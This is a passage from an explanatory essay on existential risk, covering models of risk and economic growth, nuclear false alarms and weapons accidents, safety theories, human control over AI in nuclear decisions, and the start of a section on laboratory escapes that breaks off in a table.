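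A process may also run too fast for anyone to correct, as with trading programs. As automation spreads, more systems will run without people taking part in each step. But technology can also speed up our response to errors. An automatic circuit breaker cuts the power in a fraction of a second, long before an electrician could reach the switch.

Wider access raises *c*, as Torres's calculation about the doomsday button showed. Access to knowledge may matter as much as access to equipment. Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every mouse it infected. The virus did not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The researchers soon published their work in the open literature, where anyone could read it. Scarce materials can still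 limit access after knowledge is published. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes and large plants that are easy to identify, whereas Bostrom's self-copying machines would need neither.

The last mechanism is the loss of trial and error. Bostrom argued that people learned to manage danger from disasters that occurred repeatedly and left survivors, such as car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents like Chernobyl. An existential catastrophe allows no such learning, so all three factors could stay higher than necessary until a weak safeguard failed and caused the catastrophe. Smaller accidents are a poor test of defences that only a very large one would strain.

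### A small yearly risk over a long time

If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − r)^n. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent therefore gives about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance. Any constant risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero.

This need not happen if the yearly risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the chance of surviving forever as e^(−X), where *e* is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *X* is the sum of the risk over all future time. If *X* is infinite, the chance is zero. Humanity has some chance of never suffering such a catastrophe if the risk falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite.

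The table compares four paths, three of which start from the same risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 per cent | 63% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Constant at 0.1 per cent | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Starts at 0.1 per cent and falls slowly: to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 | 6.7% | 21% | 37% |
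| Starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 50 years | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

When the risk halves every 50 years, almost all the danger comes early, and the total never rises much above 7 per cent. With the slower decline, the risk still falls every year, but the total grows without limit. Even so, humanity would have about a 40 per cent chance of surviving a million years, so someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries has less reason to worry about whether *X* is infinite.

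Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that simply stopping technological progress cannot make humanity safe in the long run if existing technology already carries some risk. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If that happened often enough, one repetition would probably end in catastrophe.

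### Safety from wealth and experiment

Life has become safer for most people as technology has grown more powerful, even though the mechanisms described so far all increase the danger. Airliners, for example, became larger and faster, so one mistake by a pilot or mechanic could kill more people. Yet the risk of dying in a plane crash in the United States fell steeply, as Pinker reported in *Enlightenment Now*. The accident rate fell by more than enough to offset the larger number of people on board.

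A plane crash does not spread to other aircraft, as accidents with some other technologies can, so the rest of the industry survives to learn from it. In terms of the formula, engineers steadily lowered *c* while *g* stayed practically zero. Aviation shows that more powerful machines can be safer overall, but not that people could have made them safer without the crashes.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning in this way. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that between 1870 and 1970 almost every increase in industrialisation and wealth came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. The abstract of the version republished in the *Financial Analysts Journal* (Wildavsky, 1981) cited British figures in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. Wildavsky concluded that a government which spends heavily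 on removing one hazard may protect a small group but leave everyone else less safe, because the money could have made society richer and therefore safer.

Wildavsky held to this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, he denied that the accident refuted his earlier article, "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" (Wildavsky, 1979). People had become more afraid of hazards in almost every part of life at once. He thought it unlikely that so many real dangers had grown so quickly, and suggested looking for the cause of this fear in people's perceptions.

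In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky contrasted preventing harm in advance with resilience, by which he meant the ability to learn from errors and recover in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of the book, presents this as an argument about knowledge. In a free and decentralised society, many people take small risks, and when some of them are harmed, everyone else learns where the dangers are. A central authority that forbids people to take these risks also prevents them from gaining that knowledge.

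This is a serious argument against trying to eliminate every risk. Almost any new chemical or machine could conceivably lead to disaster, so a rule against all such risks would ban nearly everything, including new medicines and safety equipment. But Wildavsky's evidence is weaker when applied to existential risk. Part of the link between income and survival may run the other way, since illness makes people poorer. More importantly, death rates include only disasters that have happened. In the second half of the century that Wildavsky praised, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear arsenals that might have destroyed civilisation. The figures for accident and disease don't reflect that danger because the war never happened.

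Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His defence of trial and error works when the errors are small enough to survive and people can tell in advance that they will be.

### A model in which risk rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the argument about wealth to extinction. They begin by assuming that each stage of technology carries its own yearly risk, so the danger at each stage depends on how long humanity stays there. If one stage has a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, a civilisation that takes 50 years to pass through it has about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while one that takes 25 years has about a 4.9 per cent chance. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk, as long as later stages become safe enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If they don't, catastrophe is eventually certain at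 either speed.

That leaves open why later stages should be safer. In the authors' answer, people choose how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for a system that detects new diseases. The model has two equations:

C = A × x

δ = k × A^α × x^β

*A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. *C* is what they do consume, and *x* is the share of possible consumption they keep. The yearly risk, δ, rises with technology and falls when people give up more consumption. The constant *k* sets the general level of danger, α measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

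Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If people keep their old level of consumption and use the whole gain for safety, *x* falls to 1/2 and the risk halves, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. People would probably divide the gain between consumption and safety, and the model calculates the division that would serve them best.

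When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the future they would lose in a catastrophe is worth less than it will be later, so they accept the risks of new technologies. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less and survival becomes more valuable, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in models of pollution.

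The simulation starts in 1949, taken here as the year when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Today's risk of a man-made existential catastrophe is set at about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure borrowed from the economist Nicholas Stern. The risk rises until about 2049, then declines. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A sudden advance equal to ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

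The decline after the peak is slow. With the simulation's values, the yearly risk eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the total risk comes after 2049, when the yearly risk is already falling. Passing the peak would be good news, but people would have to maintain the safety measures for centuries, and a 35 per cent chance of catastrophe remains even with the best possible policy throughout.

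In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner used an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that stagnation is the risky choice and growth leads to safety. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more qualified. It concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival, but above it the two goals conflict.

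### What the result depends on

The mathematical assumptions are demanding. Sacrifice must reduce risk more strongly than technology raises it, so β must be greater than α. Otherwise people could keep the risk down only by letting their consumption fall towards zero, which the paper counts as another way of destroying civilisation. β must also be greater than 1, so each further sacrifice brings a smaller benefit than the last.

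People must also lose interest in extra consumption quickly enough as they grow richer, which in the model means that a parameter, γ, must be greater than 1. At the model's value of 1.5, someone whose consumption doubles values the next pound only about a third as much as before. If γ is 1 or less, people always find more consumption worth some danger, the yearly risk never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain eventually. The evidence cited for a γ above 1 comes from studies of ordinary economic choices, and nobody has observed how a much richer society would trade consumption against the risk of extinction.

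Aschenbrenner had already warned in the 2020 version, which he wrote alone, that an existential catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to the 2020 model. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology. The 2024 model partly meets this objection because technology now raises risk directly, and the authors say in a footnote that they believe it is robust to his criticism. It still assumes that people can buy safety by giving up consumption. That assumption is reasonable for a disease detection system, but less obviously so for a danger nobody has noticed, since people cannot pay to prevent something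 they do not know about.

The assumption of optimal policy is probably the weakest. The model has a single planner who weighs costs and benefits for everyone, but real governments compete. One commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of conquest can lead a country to develop dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could reduce the benefit of faster growth or reverse it. They also cite researchers who think the world's present response to existential risk is far from optimal, even by governments' usual cost-benefit standards.

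A participant in another discussion, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, compared the risk curve to a mountain. If humanity is still near the bottom and the peak is very high, stopping might be safer than climbing. In the model, no stopping place is safe forever. But a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year still gives an average survival of 1,000 years, and climbing would increase the danger to people alive today. The participant also suggested lowering the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not oppose this. They say their argument gives no reason to leave risky technologies unregulated, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

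The argument also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology and not from having it. Missiles on alert create a risk for as long as they exist, so it helps to shorten that period. The fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere concerned a single event. If every experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, as in a model by the economist Chad Jones that resembles Russian roulette. Never doing the most dangerous experiments would reduce it. Speed could increase the risk if researchers started a second experiment before learning from the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that good policy can favour faster progress here too, but only under certain conditions. Some safety measures, such as testing sewage for new diseases, can cover many experiments, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

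### When power outpaces protection

The case for growth therefore depends on which technologies advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly consider speeding up all technologies together, but they note that it may often be possible to advance some without others. Speeding up vaccine research and slowing research on methods for engineering pathogens would probably reduce the risk of a pandemic more than changing the speed of all research.

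Protective technologies can work at each layer of defence. Better containment in laboratories lowers *c*, early detection and vaccines lower *g*, and food stores or self-sufficient shelters lower *e*. Suppose a new technique doubles the chance of a serious outbreak and triples the chance that such an outbreak becomes global. Without better protection, the probability of extinction rises sixfold. If better shelters cut *e* to a third of its original value, the probability of extinction still doubles. To restore the original risk, protection has to cut the product of the three factors sixfold.

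Restoring that level is enough for a single period, but not for the long run. If protection grows only as fast as power, the yearly risk stays constant, and a constant yearly risk eventually leads to disaster. Long-term safety requires protection to keep growing faster than power.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety gains on danger too slowly. The danger grows with technology, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Whenever elapsed time *t* grows tenfold, these measures cut the risk from any given technology about a hundredfold. If the danger grows less than tenfold over the same period, the total risk over all future years is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If faster progress makes the danger grow thirtyfold instead, the yearly risk still falls by about two-thirds, but the total is infinite and the chance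 of surviving forever is zero.

Protection may not advance fast enough. Bostrom thought a destructive self-copying machine would be much easier to build than an effective defence against one, so there would be a dangerous period even if the defence came later. The mousepox accident was a small example of such a gap between threat and defence, since the altered virus killed half of the vaccinated mice.

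## What do nuclear false alarms and weapons accidents show?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of efforts to keep safeguards ahead of destructive power. Nobody has launched a nuclear missile because of a false alarm, and no nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. But warning computers have displayed attacks that were not happening, and bombers have crashed with hydrogen bombs on board. The public often learned only years later how serious these events were.

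### How a false alarm could become a war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes inadvertent attacks from accidental and unauthorised use. In accidental use, a weapon explodes because its safety devices fail, for instance in a plane crash. In unauthorised use, someone fires a missile without an order from the country's leaders. An inadvertent attack is the kind of accidental war described earlier, in which leaders order a launch because they believe a false alarm. Codes and locks can stop a rogue officer but not an inadvertent attack, because the order would be genuine.

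Such an order would come at the end of a chain that begins with sensors. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the American chain for the US Senate. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that fools one will probably not fool the other. Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that runs the warning centre in Colorado, then compare the data with colleagues at other command posts.

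The US military evaluates warnings of a missile attack in up to three kinds of conference call. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to look at ambiguous data. If a threat still seems possible, a threat assessment conference brings in senior commanders, who start to protect bombers and command aircraft. Only a missile attack conference brings in the president. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have been a threat to North America. Two alarms that year reached the second stage, and by October 1980 no alarm had ever reached the third.

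The whole process has to fit into a few minutes. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner and destroy the command posts. Both countries have therefore prepared to launch their own missiles before incoming ones land. Barrett and colleagues describe two versions of this policy. "Launch under attack" requires evidence from both satellites and radar, while "launch on warning" requires only one of them. They assume that both countries wait for both kinds of evidence in calm times and accept one in a crisis. Accepting one gives leaders longer to decide but lets more false alarms through. Nobody outside the two governments can be sure this assumption is right, partly because military planners may keep the policy vague on purpose.

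### A bomber breaks up over North Carolina

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), one bomb's parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, as they would have if the crew had dropped it on a target. The bomb could have exploded with about 260 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

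A single low-voltage switch prevented the bomb from exploding. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, later reviewed the accident while checking a popular account of it, and found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, notes that Jones found major errors in the popular account, including an exaggerated figure for the bomb's power. Jones still agreed that at least one of the bombs had come close to exploding.

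The break-up of the aircraft seems to have imitated a normal bombing run, so some of the safety devices described as having "failed" probably did what their designers intended, but at the wrong time. If one event can defeat three of four safety devices, they offer much less protection than four independent devices would. The Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock for another seven years, and stopped only after two more had crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

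### False attacks on American screens

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Colonel William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He soon called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. This account comes from Robert Gates's memoirs, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The numbers are uncertain, since a later National Security Archive posting gives the number of missiles on the warning screens as 1,400. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

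NORAD was using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test its computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this explanation, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

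The alarm ended because neither the satellites nor the radars showed an attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, and because relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO's summary of a federal audit.

Another false alarm occurred on 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The command telephoned NORAD, where officers had seen no sign of an attack.

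Hart and Goldwater traced the alarm to a message that NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Officers elsewhere recognised the mistake within minutes because they also received data directly from some of the sensors, which showed nothing. The missile numbers also followed no plausible pattern and differed from one command post to another.

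Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and produced another false warning of an attack. The bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

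### Petrov, a Norwegian rocket and Okinawa

The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when satellites indicated several incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received repeated launch warnings at a station near Moscow (UPI, 2019) but judged them false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile motors.

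Tension was high this time. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors and the Soviet leaders would have had to make their own decisions, so the evidence does not establish the popular claim that he saved the world. Barrett and colleagues treat the event as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment that went no further.

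On 25 January 1995, a Russian false alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Scientists had launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and to Russian radar crews it looked like a possible Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case in which a warning system led an American or Russian leader to consider immediate nuclear retaliation. It is unclear how seriously Yeltsin considered retaliating, and historians have far fewer official records of this alarm than of the ones at NORAD.

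The evidence is weaker still for a story about the Cuban Missile Crisis. John Bordne, a former American airman, has said that missile crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa received an apparently valid order to launch nuclear cruise missiles in October 1962. In his account, Captain William Bassett held back because American forces were not at their highest level of alert and most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Other veterans who served with the missiles on Okinawa dispute this, and no public document confirms it. If true, it would be the most alarming case, because the mistake would have been in the launch order itself rather than in a warning system.

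### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Researchers disagree about whether good management could prevent such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will occasionally fail badly however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the operators do not expect and may not see. They are also tightly coupled, so one step quickly sets off the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. The 1980 alarm had both features. A message meant to test a telephone line looked like a report of an attack, and the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of one.

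High-reliability theory is more hopeful. Its supporters studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In a summary quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that they believe a well-designed organisation can "compensate for well-known human frailties". Its leaders put safety first, provide backups for people and machines, train constantly and let junior staff act on what they see. On a carrier, for example, a junior sailor who notices something loose on the deck can stop the next landing.

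Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose it because it seemed to favour the optimists. Its managers had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accident had led to a nuclear explosion or a war. If the optimists were right, the archives should contain few serious near misses and good evidence that the military had learned from them. Sagan looked at the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1968 bomber crash in Greenland and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

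Sagan found many near misses that outsiders had not known about, some of them similar. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had been running a tape that simulated an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, NORAD again mistook simulated data for an attack. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, Sagan blamed poor learning partly on the narrow interests of people inside these organisations, who have reasons to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of the way they designed the system.

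In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had managed the nuclear arsenal less successfully than people knew, but more successfully than they should have expected. He attributed the remaining problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence.

His evidence counts heavily against the idea that reliable organisations learn from nearly every mistake, but it does not prove Perrow right. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so we cannot easily say how many years without a disaster would count against it. Both sides can also cite the same event, one to show how easily the system fails and the other to show how well it recovers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools and recommend studying how the whole system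 controls its hazards. Reliable parts alone do not make a system safe, because an accident can happen while every part works as specified. Some of the bomb's devices probably worked as specified in the Goldsboro accident.

### When a safeguard creates a new danger

Engineers usually make a system safer by adding backups. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will give false alarms on only one day in a million. But if a shared fault, such as a software error, sets off both on one day in 10,000, double false alarms become about a hundred times as common. The second sensor still helps, but far less than it would if the failures were independent.

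A backup can also cause the event it is meant to guard against. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications failed, its crew could report whether the base was still there. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, the result would have looked to commanders in the United States much like the start of a Soviet attack.

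Sagan described a false alarm during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan returned to the subject in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, where he asked whether, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. Any guard could be a thief, so each extra guard adds a small risk, as does each extra holder of Torres's doomsday button. People may also become less careful when they think someone else is watching, or take greater risks because they feel protected.

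Governments want nuclear weapons, unlike most dangerous technologies, to work whenever leaders give a valid order, even after a devastating attack, and never to work otherwise. Measures that help meet one of these demands often make the other harder to meet. Suppose a country has two warning sensors that err independently, and each misses one real attack in 100 and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the country acts only when both sensors report an attack, it will have a false alarm on one day in a million but miss about two in 100 real attacks. If it acts when either sensor reports one, it will miss only one real attack in 10,000 but have a false alarm on about two days in 1,000. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error, but whoever sets the rule still has to trade one against the other.

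This conflict also affected the senators' judgement of the 1980 alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the false warning could have started a war, and also whether officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Officers who learn to dismiss strange readings are less likely to start a war by mistake, but also less likely to recognise an attack that begins strangely.

### The reply that the safeguards worked

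Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The machines produced false information, but trained people recognised it and prevented any irreversible step, so "the total system worked properly". A commentary on Warrior Maven uses their report to argue that claims of a near miss "appear to be greatly exaggerated". Starting the bombers' engines was meant to save the aircraft if the attack was real, and many more steps were needed before anyone could use a weapon.

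The argument that the safeguards worked is convincing for the June 1980 false alarm, when several independent checks remained, but less so for the Goldsboro accident, where one switch remained. The phrase "near miss" covers both, so people who use it should say how many safeguards were left and whether the same cause could have disabled them.

Some of the safeguards also depended on circumstances nobody controlled. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been tenser. Both conditions were plausible. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles from submarines in an exercise, and one appeared to follow such an unusual path that American officers called a threat assessment conference.

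Human judgement also helped, though it did not always follow the rules. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast indicated a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom, who joined the conference call, wrote the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officers should technically have opened a more urgent call to Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but had only considered it. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

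The record gives stronger evidence for some safeguards than for others. Officers resolved thousands of detections at the first stage in 1979 and 1980, so there is good evidence that this stage works. There were only four threat assessment conferences in that period, and four successes are weak evidence, since a safeguard that failed one time in ten would still have a 66 per cent chance of succeeding four times in a row. For the last safeguard, a leader's refusal to launch, the Norwegian rocket incident may be the only evidence.

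### An estimate of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it, to estimate the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In their model, such a war can start from three kinds of mistaken warning: a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment, a lesser alarm that nobody manages to explain in time during a crisis, or a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country. For each kind, the model multiplies how often it occurs by the chance that it reaches the leaders and the chance that they then launch. Adding the results gives a yearly rate *x*, and the chance of at least one such launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

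The chance of failing to explain a lesser alarm in time is e^(−w/y), where *w* is the time available for a decision and *y* is the average time it takes to identify a false alarm. If officers need two minutes on average and have six, they will fail to explain about 5 per cent of alarms in time. If they have only two minutes, the figure rises to 37 per cent.

The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, when each year had 43 to 255 display conferences about possible threats and either zero or two threat assessments. The model assumes that Russian systems are similar. It also assumes that the chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is between zero and 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. On these assumptions, the United States and Russia would spend less than one day a year in crisis on average, yet crises account for about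 half of the estimated risk.

The chance that leaders would launch is the hardest figure to justify, because none ever has. Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which leaders held back. With one case and no launch, this method gives an average probability of one in three. The result is high mainly because one case cannot lower the starting average of one half very far.

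They then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. The table gives the yearly probabilities from their June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published article.

| | If leaders might believe an alarm at any time | If leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90 per cent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
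| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A constant risk of 0.9 per cent a year would give about a 36 per cent chance of inadvertent war in 50 years. But the top of the interval in the first column is 350 times the bottom, so the median deserves little weight on its own. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. They suspect that their figures for crises and terrorism are too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways a war could start. When they checked their results against 37 years of history without such a war, they could reject only an average risk above about 8 per cent a year.

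The comparisons between policies are more useful, though they also depend on the model. Moving submarines away from the other country's coast helps because it gives leaders more time to decide, which supports the view that short decision times are among the largest sources of danger. The estimate also doesn't cover what happens after a launch. Whether humanity survived would depend on how many more weapons were launched and how badly a nuclear winter damaged harvests.

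### Warning, treaties and AI in 2026

Governments have improved their warning systems since the 1980s. The United States has launched newer infrared satellites, and in 2015 Russia began to replace the type of satellite that had misled Petrov's station. But both countries kept hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes, a practice the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). Sagan argued in *On the Brink* that no reasonable nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on such high alert.

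New dangers have also appeared. In 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, for reasons related to the war in Ukraine. Barrett and colleagues had noted that in a nuclear crisis Russia might treat such an attack as the start of a first strike. Their model also covers only two countries, but the US Defense Department has reported that China is working towards its own ability to launch on warning. Each additional country ready to launch on warning adds another source of false alarms. Lyons (2026) argues in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that the United States can no longer judge its forces only by whether they could deter one major nuclear adversary.

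New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's end removes a source of information that could help each government interpret what the other is doing. It does not in itself make a false alarm more likely, because the treaty never required either country to take missiles off alert. The Arms Control Association's *Risky Business*, written when the treaty was due to expire in 2021, argued that losing it would increase the need for other measures against accidents and misunderstandings. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe one such measure, a 1988 agreement to give notice of missile tests.

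In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans, not AI, in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. In the 1980s, before modern AI, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders semi-automatically if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership, although a few officers in a bunker were still involved.

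A commitment to have a person make the final decision does not limit how governments use AI before that point, to sort sensor data or assess a threat. In June 1980, officers could tell that NORAD's processed warning of an attack was false because they could compare it with data that came straight from the sensors. If software combined all the data into a single assessment, a person would still make the decision but might have no independent data to check the assessment against.

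## What do laboratory escapes show about unintended pandemics?

A very small laboratory mistake could do harm on a world scale, because a virus may already be spreading from person to person by the time staff discover that it has escaped. If it is, nothing they do inside the laboratory will stop it, whereas a false missile alarm becomes harmless once officers recognise it as false. Laboratory escapes have happened for more than a century, but only one seems to have led to a pandemic, leaving aside COVID-19, whose origin is unresolved.

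### From a slip to a pandemic

A laboratory error causes a pandemic only if several things happen. Someone must come into contact with a live pathogen, for instance by cleaning up a leak without gloves, and develop an infection that nobody detects in time. That person must then infect others, and health officials must fail to contain the outbreak. Laboratories mostly try to prevent the initial contact, using equipment and procedures graded in biosafety levels from BSL-1 to BSL-4, the strictest.

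Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory has one staff infection every 500 years, that it misses half of such infections, that one missed infection in five starts an outbreak, and that officials fail to contain one outbreak in four. The annual chance of a pandemic is then 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1 in 20,000. Better gloves would reduce the rate of staff infections, and regular staff testing, which *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* examines, would reduce the share that the laboratory misses.

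Luck matters most at the start of an outbreak. Let R be the average number of people each patient infects. In a simple model where the number infected varies randomly from patient to patient (following a geometric distribution), an outbreak that begins with one person has a 1/R chance of dying out if R is above 1. If R is 2, half of these outbreaks die out. With ten separate infections, the chance that all ten die out is about 1 in 1,000.

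Once an outbreak gets past its first few patients, its size depends on how easily the disease spreads and how people respond. The amount of virus that escaped hardly matters by then, so a single droplet could start as large a pandemic as a broken flask.

### Five escapes

In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven outbreaks that they attribute to laboratories or vaccine makers, including every outbreak in this table except the one in Birmingham.

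| Escape | Deaths | Spread | Evidence of a laboratory source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 1977 | Estimates vary widely | Worldwide | Strong evidence that someone had stored the virus; no proof of how it got out |
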